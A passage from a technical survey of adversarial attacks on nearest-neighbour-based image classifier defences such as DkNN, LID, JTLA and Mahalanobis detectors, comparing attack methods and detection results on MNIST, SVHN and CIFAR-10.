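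Matching the first layer may also waste much of the perturbation budget. The attack targets only that layer, where pixel changes have had the least chance to grow, and if the match is only partial, the objective does not constrain later layers.

Sitawarin and Wagner built an attack that aims at the vote itself. It starts from m guide samples x₁, …, x_m instead of one. For a search on raw pixels, a simple version would be

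minimise Σ_i w_i · ‖x_i − (x + δ)‖₂²,

where w_i is 1 if guide i belongs to the wrong class that the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. This pulls the image towards the wrong class and pushes it away from the others. But it treats all distances alike, and the vote does not. A stored image gets one vote if it is among the k nearest, however close it is, and no vote if it is not. Bringing a distant guide slightly closer gains nothing, and neither does bringing a guide that already votes even closer.

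The attack therefore needs a threshold. Let η be the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Guide i votes if its distance from the attacked image is at most η, so the quantity that matters is the gap u between its distance and η. The exact rule jumps from one vote to none at u = 0 and has no useful gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner replace the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu)).

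The steepness α, which they set to 4, controls how closely the curve follows the jump. The curve's slope, α · σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)), determines how strongly each guide pulls.

| Gap between distance and threshold | Does the guide vote? | σ(u) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 0 | just | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 1 | no | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 2 | no | 1.00 | 0.001 |

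A guide 0.5 beyond the threshold pulls strongly, because a modest change could bring it within the threshold. A guide 2 beyond the threshold pulls about 300 times less, so it barely affects the attack. DkNN scales feature vectors to length one, so two of them are never more than 2 apart, and a guide is always less than 2 beyond the threshold. On raw pixels, distances have a much larger range, and the pull can fall almost to zero.

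To attack DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner add up the same terms over all the layers:

minimise Σ_λ Σ_i w_i · σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ),

where f_λ gives the representation at layer λ and η_λ is that layer's threshold. Every part of this expression has a gradient with respect to the pixels. The sum also lets the attack gain votes wherever they are cheapest. If a small pixel change moves the representation a long way at the third layer but hardly at all at the first, the gradient mostly reflects the third.

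The remaining choices are shortcuts. The guides are the 75 images from one wrong class whose first-layer representations are closest to the input's. Because they all come from a wrong class, every w_i is 1 and the attack only pulls the input towards the guides. The attack fixes each threshold at the average distance from a training image to its k-th neighbour, which avoids a new neighbour search at every step. These guides and thresholds become less accurate as the image changes, so *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) later updated both during the attack.

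For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack expresses each pixel as a function that cannot leave the permitted range, so the perturbation never exceeds the budget. For ℓ2, it penalises large changes and searches for a suitable penalty weight.

### Results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with the original network design and k = 75. They tested only MNIST because earlier research had found other datasets easier to attack. Their attack ran for 400 steps, with little tuning. They compared it with Papernot and McDaniel's first-layer attack and with a simple baseline called the mean attack. The mean attack blends the input with the average image of the nearest wrong class until the prediction changes.

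| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Mean ℓ2 size of successful changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – |
| Mean attack | none | 13.13% | 4.41 |
| First-layer match | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 |
| First-layer match | ℓ2 penalty | 16.02% | 3.46 |
| First-layer match | ℓ2 of about 3.48 | 50.04% | 3.44 |
| Sigmoid vote | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 |
| Sigmoid vote | ℓ2 penalty | 0.00% | 2.16 |
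| Sigmoid vote | ℓ2 of about 3.48 | 0.59% | 3.38 |

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an attack that matches the first layer's representation lowers DkNN's accuracy by about ten percentage points, while the new attack, which targets the neighbours' vote, lowers it by more than 80. At 0.3, the new attack reduces accuracy to zero. Papernot and McDaniel's own attack succeeded on fewer than one image in five at the same budget, so their result mainly reflected the weakness of that attack.

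The new sigmoid attack beats the older first-layer match even when their changes are almost equal in size. In the rows with an ℓ2 limit of about 3.48, the first-layer match leaves half the images correctly classified and the sigmoid attack leaves 0.59%. Bigger changes therefore do not explain the sigmoid attack's success, although at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 its successful changes are larger in the ℓ2 norm (3.48 against 2.66).

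A search on raw pixels, with no network, was much harder to fool. Under the same attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, its accuracy fell only from 95.74% to 85.14%. The version with an ℓ2 penalty reduced accuracy to 9.89%, but the successful changes averaged 6.57, three times the size needed against DkNN. Part of this difference may come from the attack's sigmoid, whose gradient can shrink on raw pixels, and the improved attack of 2020 needed smaller changes there. But Wang and colleagues tried an attack without a sigmoid on raw MNIST pixels and still measured 70.5% accuracy at a budget of 60 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.24. Their search used k = 5, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Both suggest that passing an image through an ordinary network makes its neighbours easier to change.

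### Which layers change

Sitawarin and Wagner also examined the neighbours of attacked images, using the example of a handwritten six. They show 20 neighbours of the clean image, five at each of four layers, and all are sixes. After a successful attack, most neighbours are fives, except at the first layer, where they generally remain sixes. At the last layer, almost every neighbour belongs to the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner report the same pattern for all the attacks they tried.

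Papernot and McDaniel were therefore right that the first layer resists small perturbations, but wrong to expect this to protect the prediction. Even if the first layer stays correct, it has only a quarter of the votes in this network, and the attacker can win the others.

A defender could respond by giving the first layer more weight, or by requiring a majority at every layer. But clean images also have mixed neighbours in the early layers, so either rule would misclassify or reject more of them.

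An attack can also change the neighbours at the first layer. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows another image, attacked with a different method, for which most of the five neighbours at each layer belong to the wrong class. This single example shows that an attack can change the neighbours throughout the network, but not how often this happens.

### Training a small network to imitate the vote

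Li and colleagues argue that pulling an image towards guide samples changes it more than necessary. The smallest successful change takes the image to the nearest point where the vote flips, and that point need not lie in the direction of any particular group of stored images.

They attach a single fully connected layer to one layer of the classifier and train it to predict the result of the neighbour search. This substitute has a gradient, so an attacker can run FGSM or BIM on it and use the resulting image against the real DkNN. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA also gets its gradient from a smooth replacement, but the attacker usually chooses that replacement by hand.

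The substitute learns the proportions of the vote as well as the winner. If 60 of an image's 75 neighbours are sixes and 15 are fives, the target is 0.8 for six and 0.2 for five. With p as the true proportions, q as the substitute's output and t as the winning label, the training loss for one image is

Σ_i p_i · log(p_i / q_i) − 0.3 · log q_t.

The first term is zero when the proportions match exactly, and the second rewards a high probability for the winner. The proportions matter because the winner is nearly always the image's correct label. A substitute trained on winners alone would learn almost the same task as the original classifier, and attacking it would be much like attacking the network while ignoring the neighbours. The proportions also show how close each vote was.

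The table compares DkNN's accuracy under ordinary attacks on the network with its accuracy under the same attacks run through the substitute. The budgets are 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN.

| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at the network | Aimed at the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 54.9% | 28.1% |
| MNIST | BIM | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| SVHN | BIM | 17.9% | 10.2% |
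| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 16.3% | 12.9% |

The substitute makes every attack stronger, although BIM had already left little accuracy to remove. The MNIST and SVHN figures for attacks on the network are identical to those Papernot and McDaniel published, so Li and colleagues probably took them from that paper. If so, differences between the two sets of trained networks could explain some of the gain.

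Li and colleagues also report reducing accuracy on MNIST to 5.71% with an average ℓ2 change of 1.49, and compare this with Sitawarin and Wagner's 17.44% at 3.48. Sitawarin and Wagner's figures, however, come from an attack that limits the ℓ∞ size of the change and does not minimise its ℓ2 size. The 1.49 is also surprisingly low, because the improved attack of 2020, which searches specifically for small ℓ2 changes, needed 1.75 on average. The networks and test images were different, but the discrepancy is reason enough not to rely on the exact figure of 1.49.

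An attacker does not need to attach the substitute to the same layer that the defence searches. Attacks on a search of the third layer worked best with the substitute attached there, but attaching it to the second layer also worked well.

### A stronger attack on colour photographs

All the networks in these tests had ordinary training. Wang and colleagues instead attacked a VGG16 network with adversarial training, on CIFAR-10. Their method, ASK-Attack, maximises the ASK loss that they also use for training.

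At each layer it targets, the attack finds the input's K nearest training images in every class. It then uses PGD to raise the loss within the perturbation budget. Unlike Sitawarin and Wagner's attack, it pushes the image away from its own class as well as pulling it towards others, and it has no threshold to estimate.

The loss also gives the most weight to the wrong class that is easiest to reach. The attack averages the cosine similarities to each class, divides the average by a temperature of 0.03 and takes the exponential. If one wrong class has an average similarity of 0.70 and another 0.60, the first counts e^(0.10/0.03), or about 28, times as much. The attack can switch to a different class if one becomes closer, but this made little difference. With Euclidean distance, a version that fixed the target class in advance left 32.4% accuracy at block 3, compared with 32.2% for the version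 that could switch.

The table gives the accuracy of a DkNN classifier on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with five neighbours per layer. Wang and colleagues mainly searched for neighbours in the third and fourth of VGG16's five blocks, which resisted attack best.

| Blocks searched | Sitawarin and Wagner's attack | AdvKNN | ASK-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
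| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Both | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

The two older attacks are about equally effective here, but ASK-Attack lowers accuracy much further in every row. The differences far exceed the variation between repeated trials, which is less than one point. On Imagenette with a ResNet-18, also at 8/255, accuracy was between 26.7% and 34.5% under ASK-Attack and between 44.9% and 58.8% under the other attacks. The gap was smaller at 4/255, with only 3.2 points separating ASK-Attack from Sitawarin and Wagner's method at block 3.

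Wang and colleagues ran every attack for 20 steps. More steps barely improve ASK-Attack, but Sitawarin and Wagner had run their attack for 400, so the comparison may understate its strength. Even so, the defence's accuracy under attack is no higher than its accuracy against the strongest attack. A designer who had tested only against the two older attacks would have reported 58.9% accuracy at block 3, almost 24 points too high.

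Wang and colleagues also tested DkNN's central idea, that searching more layers makes an attack harder. With K = 5, accuracy under ASK-Attack was as follows.

| Blocks searched | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 4 | 36.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 41.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 41.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 41.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 40.1% |

Adding block 3 to block 4 improves the result by about four points. Adding the earlier blocks makes almost no difference, and searching all five is slightly worse than searching two. Wang and colleagues describe the first two blocks as shallow layers that have not learned good features and have low accuracy even on clean images. The layers that Papernot and McDaniel relied on to resist an attack therefore contribute little reliable information about the class on CIFAR-10.

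Wang and colleagues tested whether hiding the search settings gives a defender some protection. They had the attacker target different blocks from the ones DkNN searched.

| Blocks DkNN searches | Attack on block 3 | Attack on block 4 | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 35.1% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| Block 4 | 55.2% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| Both | 48.2% | 41.9% | 41.0% |

An attack that targets only the wrong block is up to 18.5 points weaker. But an attacker who doesn't know which block the defence uses can target both, and this attack is at most 3.5 points weaker than the best one in each row.

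Hiding k helps even less. When DkNN used 75 neighbours at both blocks and the attack assumed 15, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 40.8% when the attacker knew k. When DkNN used 15 and the attack assumed 75, accuracy was 41.6% instead of 40.7%, so an attacker who is unsure of k can assume a large one.

The choice of reference images mattered more. When the attack picked them at random within each class instead of taking the nearest ones, accuracy at block 3 rose from 35.1% to 46.4%, which was still lower than under either older attack.

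The images that resisted ASK-Attack were mostly well inside their own class. Before the attack, 87% of them had all 50 nearest neighbours in the correct class, compared with only 23% of the images on which the attack succeeded. DkNN's votes therefore help indicate which images are easy to attack, even though they do not prevent the attack.

### Do successful attacks change what the image shows?

If an altered six really looks like a five, a classifier that outputs "five" has not made a mistake. Papernot and McDaniel's defence of their results depends on this point, but whether the altered images really look like the new class depends on whether the attack is ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

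In Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments, the ℓ2 attacks often changed the digit in a meaningful way. One faded the line that distinguishes a six from a five, leaving an image that a person could read as either. Most of these changes were subtle, but some were prominent. The ℓ∞ attacks usually spread the change over the whole image and left the digit recognisable. They concede that some of their printed examples are exceptions, including fours whose tops have closed so that they resemble nines, and a three that looks close to an eight.

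This difference comes from how each attack can distribute the change across pixels, not from the overall size of the change. The ℓ2 attack reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero with changes averaging 2.16 in the ℓ2 norm, while the ℓ∞ attack's changes averaged 3.48. An ℓ2 size of 2.16 is enough to turn four pixels from white to black, which could break a thin stroke. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 allows no pixel to change by more than a fifth of the full range, so a white stroke stays fairly bright. Some images from the ℓ2 attack may therefore no longer have a clear label, which makes the zero accuracy weaker evidence against DkNN than it appears and the 17.44% under the ℓ∞ attack harder to dismiss.

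These are the judgements of researchers looking at their own images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann, Papernot and colleagues (2020) asked other people to judge the images. They tried to change which digit people see in an MNIST image while staying within an ℓ∞ budget. Their automated method starts from the nearest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations to line it up with the input. They also made some images by hand. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people shown the image agreed on a new digit.

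| ℓ∞ budget | Automated method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

At a budget of 0.3, deliberate attempts to change the digit people see worked about a quarter of the time at best. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack fooled DkNN on every image at that budget without trying to change the digit, so most of those images probably still showed the original one. The comparison is imperfect, because the 70% rule leaves out images that merely became ambiguous, and a more skilful attempt might have changed more digits. But changed digits are very unlikely to explain a success rate of 100%, and they should explain even less of the attack's success at 0.2.

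Papernot and McDaniel may still have been right about their own images. Their attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, close to the automated method's 21%, and both procedures move an image towards the closest example of another class. The similar rates could be a coincidence. If they are not, their attack succeeded mainly on digits that were already close to another digit, and the changes in meaning were a property of that attack, not a requirement for fooling DkNN. For SVHN, where the attack succeeded on 70.0% of images, there is no comparable measurement, so the claim depends on Papernot and McDaniel's own inspection.

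They also concluded that ℓp norms are a poor way to define a small change, and suggested looking for a measure closer to human perception. Tramèr and colleagues agree about the norms but show that a perfect measure would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If a distance always placed an image closer to images with the same human label than to images with a different one, a nearest-neighbour search using that distance would classify every image correctly. Finding a reliable measure of attack size is in this sense the same problem as finding reliable neighbours for a defence.

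Until someone solves this problem, experiments need budgets small enough that the correct label rarely changes. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 is clearly too large. One network in Tramèr and colleagues' study provably kept its label for 87% of test images under any change up to that size. It agreed with people on only 12% of the images made by hand, because it kept the old label after the digit had changed.

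Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide a similar check for CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using 8/255, the same budget as the ASK-Attack tests. From a small study of images that had fooled their best network, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, and that people would classify about 90% correctly. Their network was much more robust than Wang and colleagues', and other researchers have found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people too, so 10% is probably too high for ASK-Attack. A DkNN classifier with 35.1% accuracy gets about 65 images in 100 wrong, and perhaps ten of those errors could be due to images that no longer fit their labels.

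## Do low credibility and detector scores expose the attacks that succeed?

Sitawarin and Wagner's attack makes DkNN mislabel most MNIST images, but this does little harm if DkNN also rejects those images. Papernot and McDaniel meant low credibility to identify such images, and detectors such as LID and JTLA are also designed to catch them.

An attack on such a defence can end in one of three ways. Attacked images with wrong labels may pass the check. The check may catch them, but only at a threshold that also rejects too many normal images. Or the attacker may have to change the image more to pass the check, which helps the defender if the change becomes visible. Telling these outcomes apart requires the detection rate, the share of normal images rejected at the same threshold, and the size of the attacker's changes.

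### Rejecting predictions with low credibility

Sitawarin and Wagner tried rejecting every MNIST image with a credibility below 0.1, but 28% of the attacked images still passed at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3. Most attacked images did score below 0.1, while about 55% of clean test images scored between 0.9 and 1.

A defender needs to know how many attacked images DkNN accepts with a wrong label. At a budget of 0.2, DkNN mislabels 82.56% of attacked images. If 28% of those pass the threshold, it accepts about 23% of all attacked images with a wrong label (0.8256 × 0.28). Sitawarin and Wagner do not specify whether the 28% covers only successful attacks. If it also covers images that DkNN still labels correctly, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 28%. At a budget of 0.3, every attack succeeds, so the share is 43% in either case.

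The threshold therefore stops more than half of the successful attacks at both budgets, but it lowers accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%. Nearly all of that loss comes from images that DkNN would have labelled correctly. DkNN rejects between 7.7% and 8.9% of clean images, depending on how many of its few errors it also rejects. This is consistent with the calibration guarantee, which limits rejections to about 10% at this threshold.

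Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks with a budget of 0.2. DkNN would reject roughly 60 successful attacks and accept 23, but it would also reject at least 760 ordinary images. This might be manageable if a person can review the rejected images, but perhaps not if the system has to act on every image.

Sitawarin and Wagner expect a threshold to be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB, where more ordinary images have low credibility. But the calibration guarantee still applies, so a threshold of 0.1 should reject at most about 10% of ordinary images. The extra difficulty is more likely to cause missed attacks, because credibility compares an input with the calibration images. If many of those have neighbours from several classes, an attacked image with mixed neighbours will look less unusual.

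### Raising credibility with a larger change

The attack in these tests was designed to change the label, not to raise credibility. An attacker needs many more neighbours from the wrong class to make an image look normal than to change its label. If an image's 300 neighbours are split between two classes, the wrong label wins with 151, but the other 149 then lower its credibility. Even if every neighbour in the last three layers has the wrong label, credibility is still reduced by the 75 neighbours in the first layer if they keep the correct one. The early layers therefore help to keep credibility low, even though they do not protect the prediction.

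The table shows how credibility varied with the attack. The averages for the attacks cover only images that changed DkNN's prediction.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Mean ℓ2 size | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | – | 0.664 |
| Mean attack | none | 4.41 | 0.017 |
| First-layer match | ℓ2 penalty | 3.46 | 0.019 |
| First-layer match | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 2.66 | 0.081 |
| First-layer match | ℓ2 of about 3.48 | 3.44 | 0.139 |
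| Sigmoid vote | ℓ2 penalty | 2.16 | 0.048 |
| Sigmoid vote | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 3.48 | 0.104 |
| Sigmoid vote | ℓ2 of about 3.48 | 3.38 | 0.376 |

A large change does not produce high credibility by itself. The mean attack makes the largest changes but has the lowest credibility, because it stops as soon as the label changes. The two versions of the sigmoid attack with an ℓ2 constraint also differ in how far they go past that point. One penalises every change, however small, which favours results close to where the vote flips. The other has no penalty until the change reaches about 3.48, so it can keep adding neighbours that support the new label after the vote has flipped. Its changes are 56% larger on average than the first version's, and its credibility is almost eight times as high.

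A threshold of 0.1 would do little against images with a credibility of 0.376. Rejecting them would require a threshold above 0.376, at which DkNN could reject more than a third of ordinary images and still meet its calibration guarantee. Sitawarin and Wagner also suggest simple ways to raise credibility further, such as using more guide samples, more steps and a smaller distance threshold in the attack.

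Credibility does force this attacker to make larger changes. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner's ℓ2 attacks often altered the digit itself, so some of the high-credibility images may really resemble the class that DkNN predicts, and their high credibility would be appropriate. Carlini and Wagner's attack on the density detector also needed larger changes on MNIST, where evading detection nearly doubled the average ℓ2 change. Neither result shows that the same would happen with colour photographs, which are usually easier to attack.

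### Confident attacks against LID

LID ignores the neighbours' labels and measures how their distances are spread. Ma and colleagues tested it against an adaptive attack of their own, which had the form

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + α · [ℓ(x′) + LID-loss(x′)].

Here ℓ falls as the network's output moves towards the wrong label, and the LID loss falls as the image's LID becomes more normal. The attack never succeeded, even though it had no firm limit on how much it could change the image. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign that the optimisation was stuck. They found that its images either kept the correct label or still had an abnormal LID, because the gradient adjusts only the distances to the current neighbours.

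Athalye and colleagues then left LID out of the objective and searched for images that the network would misclassify with high confidence, an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, or about 4/255, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images and 98% of the normal ones, so it was hardly more likely to flag an attacked image than an unaltered one.

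Ma and colleagues trained their detector on Carlini-Wagner images with a confidence margin κ of zero, which barely cross the decision boundary. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested whether training on more confident examples would fix the problem, using 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD, a variant that also penalises the ℓ1 size of the change (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). In the main test, they trained a separate detector for each attack and each value of κ, which gave the defender more information than a real one would have.

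The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors caught. For the last column, Lu and colleagues trained one detector on Carlini-Wagner images with all five values of κ.

| κ | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, EAD | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 89.2% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 53.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 43.1% |
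| 20 | 36.8% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 31.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 48.9% | 40.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector catches most Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0 but fewer than half from κ = 20 upwards, even though it has trained on exactly those attacks. EAD evades detection more than half the time even at κ = 0. Training on a mixture of confidence levels makes the detector worse at κ = 0 and not much better at higher levels. This may be because the detector is a logistic regression with a single weight for each layer's LID. If barely successful attacks raise LID at a layer and confident ones lower it, a single weight can't separate both kinds from clean images.

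Lu and colleagues do not give the false positive rate, so these detection rates do not show the full trade-off. Detection AUC was still about 0.83 on CIFAR-10 at κ = 40, well above chance, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks but also rejected more normal images. LID did better here than in Athalye and colleagues' tests, probably because these detectors were trained on the same attack used to test them.

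High confidence alone cannot explain why LID fails, because BIM also produces confident errors, and Ma and colleagues used LID to detect 50-step BIM almost perfectly. BIM may push an image so far into the wrong class that the distances to its neighbours become unusual in another way. An attack that aims for a chosen margin can stop where these distances look ordinary.

### Attacks built on another network

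Lu and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, in which the attacker builds the images on a different network. Many of these images do not fool the target network, so the detection rates are easy to misread. The share of attacked images that the system accepts with a wrong label is again more useful. The last column below gives this share, calculated by subtracting from 100% the percentages of images that the detector caught and that passed with the correct label.

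| Dataset | Attack | κ | Wrong label without the detector | Detected | Accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1.1% | 25.9% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 20 | 42.0% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 94.8% | 36.3% | 61.4% |
| MNIST | EAD | 40 | 98.2% | 31.3% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 40 | 15.6% | 17.7% | 9.6% |
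| CIFAR-10 | EAD | 40 | 30.7% | 23.4% | 19.4% |

The detector catches only 1% of the Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0, but the network labels over 96% of them correctly. On MNIST at κ = 40, the detector catches more than a third of the images, but 61% get past it and are mislabelled. An attacker with no access to the target network can therefore defeat LID on MNIST by choosing a high confidence margin. On CIFAR-10, the same attacker gets at most about one image in five past the system, mainly because the attacks transfer poorly.

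### An attack on the neighbour counts

JTLA tests whether the neighbours at each layer have the usual mixture of labels. An earlier version of the JTLA paper, *Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020), includes an adaptive attack on detectors that use neighbour counts. The attacker knows the network fully but the detector only partly, and may not know, for example, the rejection threshold or which layers the detector uses.

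The attack tries to replace neighbours from the true class c with neighbours from a target class t. Since a vote has no useful gradient, it uses a smooth count in which every stored image of a class contributes according to its distance:

S_c(x) = Σ_ℓ Σ_{i in class c} exp(−d(f_ℓ(x), f_ℓ(x_i))² / σ_ℓ²).

Here f_ℓ gives the representation at layer ℓ, d is cosine distance and σ_ℓ controls how quickly a stored image's contribution fades. If σ_ℓ is 0.2, an image at distance 0.1 counts as 0.78 of a vote, one at 0.2 as 0.37, and one at 0.6 as almost nothing. Raghuram and colleagues choose σ_ℓ so that the k nearest neighbours hold most of the weight and share it fairly evenly. The attacker then solves

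minimise ‖δ‖₂² + λ · [log S_c(x + δ) − log S_t(x + δ)].

The first term keeps the change small. The bracket falls as the true class loses neighbours and the target class gains them. It is zero when the two classes have equal counts, and log 2, or 0.69, when the true class has twice as many. The target is the network's second most probable class. The attack runs for up to 1,000 steps and looks for the smallest λ that changes the defence's predicted class.

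JTLA did well against this attack, but not in every test. On MNIST, the version of JTLA that the attack targeted, which combines layers by Fisher's method, became much less effective as the perturbations grew. Another version, which treats the scores from all layers jointly, did better there than any competing detector. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector slightly outperformed the joint version at low false positive rates. On SVHN, a detector that measures how class scores change under random noise had the highest average precision. Tramèr and colleagues had already evaded that kind of detector on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed for it, so a good result against the neighbour attack is limited evidence of robustness.

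The attack's objective also gives JTLA an advantage. The objective sums the neighbour counts over all layers, so the attack can succeed by changing the neighbours' labels in the later layers while leaving the early ones almost unchanged. JTLA tests each layer separately and could still find the early counts abnormal for the predicted class. The attack also searches for the smallest λ that works, so little pushes it to continue once the class has changed. DkNN's credibility rose most when an attack did continue past that point. A stronger test would use an attack designed to reproduce the usual mixture of labels at every layer, for example by copying the representations of a normal image from the target class.

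Raghuram and colleagues plot these results as curves of average precision and partial AUC, which do not show the share of attacks caught at a given threshold. In Tramèr's survey of detectors, JTLA misses roughly 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and rejects roughly 20% of normal images. Even if no stronger attack existed, rejecting one normal image in five would make the detector impractical for most applications.

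The 2020 paper also shows how much protection remains at a much lower false positive rate. Raghuram and colleagues set the threshold to flag 2% of normal images and attacked the network with Carlini-Wagner, without trying to evade the detector. The system kept the network's label unless the detector flagged the image, in which case it used the detector's label. The table shows accuracy on the attacked images.

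| Dataset | Detector | κ = 0 | κ = 6 | κ = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | JTLA | 52.7% | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 19.5% | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| SVHN | JTLA | 63.3% | 47.4% | 56.2% |
| SVHN | DkNN | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| MNIST | JTLA | 88.9% | 82.6% | 86.7% |
| MNIST | DkNN | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changes, but on CIFAR-10 a modest increase in κ halves JTLA's accuracy under attack. The network alone would misclassify almost all of the attacked images, so a correct answer requires the detector to both flag the image and assign the right label.

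DkNN's low accuracy on MNIST is surprising, given that Papernot and McDaniel's version correctly classified 94.4% of Carlini-Wagner images. The difference probably comes from using credibility to detect attacks. When DkNN gives an attacked image its correct label with fairly high credibility, the image isn't flagged and the network's wrong label is kept. Flagging disagreement between the neighbours and the network, as *Deep Latent Defence* does, would avoid this.

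### Lowering the feature distance

The Mahalanobis detector is easier to attack directly because its score has an ordinary gradient. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested it on images changed so much that people can no longer recognise them, though the network still labels them correctly. This reverses the usual attack, which makes a small change to alter the label. In a pilot study with five participants, recognition of CIFAR-10 images fell to about 8% at the largest changes, while the network remained fully accurate.

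Borji set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of held-out clean images. The Mahalanobis detector, using the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, then flagged every altered image. Next, Borji had the attacker minimise

L(x′, y) + λ · d(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε,

where L is the classification loss for the correct label y and d is the Mahalanobis distance. The constraint sets a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum. In the table, the attack succeeds if the network keeps its correct label.

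| λ | Attack success | Images detected | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 12.02 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 12.05 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 12.06 |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 12.06 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 12.07 |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 12.06 |

Even a very small penalty on the distance reduces detection from 100% to zero without making the attack less successful. Penalties of 0.05 and above make the attack fail more and more often, but this does not help a defender, because the attacker chooses the penalty weight λ. The attacker also did not need to know the exact detector, since a second one, which Borji had fitted to different data, also detected none of the images.

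Adding a detector at a second layer gave little protection. When the attacker penalised distance only in the last hidden layer, a Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. Penalising distance in both layers reduced this to zero. Adversarial training did not prevent evasion either. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a penalty of 0.001 again lowered detection from 100% to zero.

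These results do not show that an attacker limited to small changes could do the same. An ℓ2 change of 12 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 22% of the pixel range, roughly seven times what a limit of 8/255 allows, which gives the attacker far more freedom to adjust the features. The Mahalanobis detector also flagged 98% of ordinary PGD images in Borji's tests, but that attack was not designed to evade the detector. The best evidence for small changes is still Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries, which lay among normal images in the last hidden layer although their pixels had changed little.

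Borji also tried a detector that measures cosine distance to the nearest neighbours. It flagged none of the altered images, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it, because their features still pointed in nearly the same direction as those of training images. The Mahalanobis detector could find them because it also accounts for how much normal features vary in each direction.

Another detector fitted a separate covariance matrix to each class. With a threshold set on held-out images, it flagged 4% of clean inputs, 95% of the unadapted adversarial images and none of the adapted ones. Borji had first set the threshold on the same clean images used to fit the detector. With that threshold, it flagged every adversarial image at every value of λ, but it also flagged 77% of new clean images.

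## Does a secret image database keep the attacker out?

Dubey and colleagues concede that their defence, which classifies an input's 50 nearest neighbours among web photographs, fails against an attacker who knows everything about it. They argue that few real attackers know that much, because it is hard to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images as the defender. The defender can also choose the images at random. The database would then work much like a password, since an attacker could know exactly how the defence works and still fail to get past it.

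### Two attacks on the search

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks to test whether keeping the database secret stops an attacker. The attacker first finds the input's K = 50 nearest neighbours, x₁ to x_K, in an attack database that stands in for the defender's. The attacker then changes the input in small steps, as in PGD.

The nearest-neighbour prediction attack (PGD-PR) adds the network's loss on the neighbours to its loss on the input. Each step is

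x ← x + a · sign[∇L(x, y) + γ Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ, y)],

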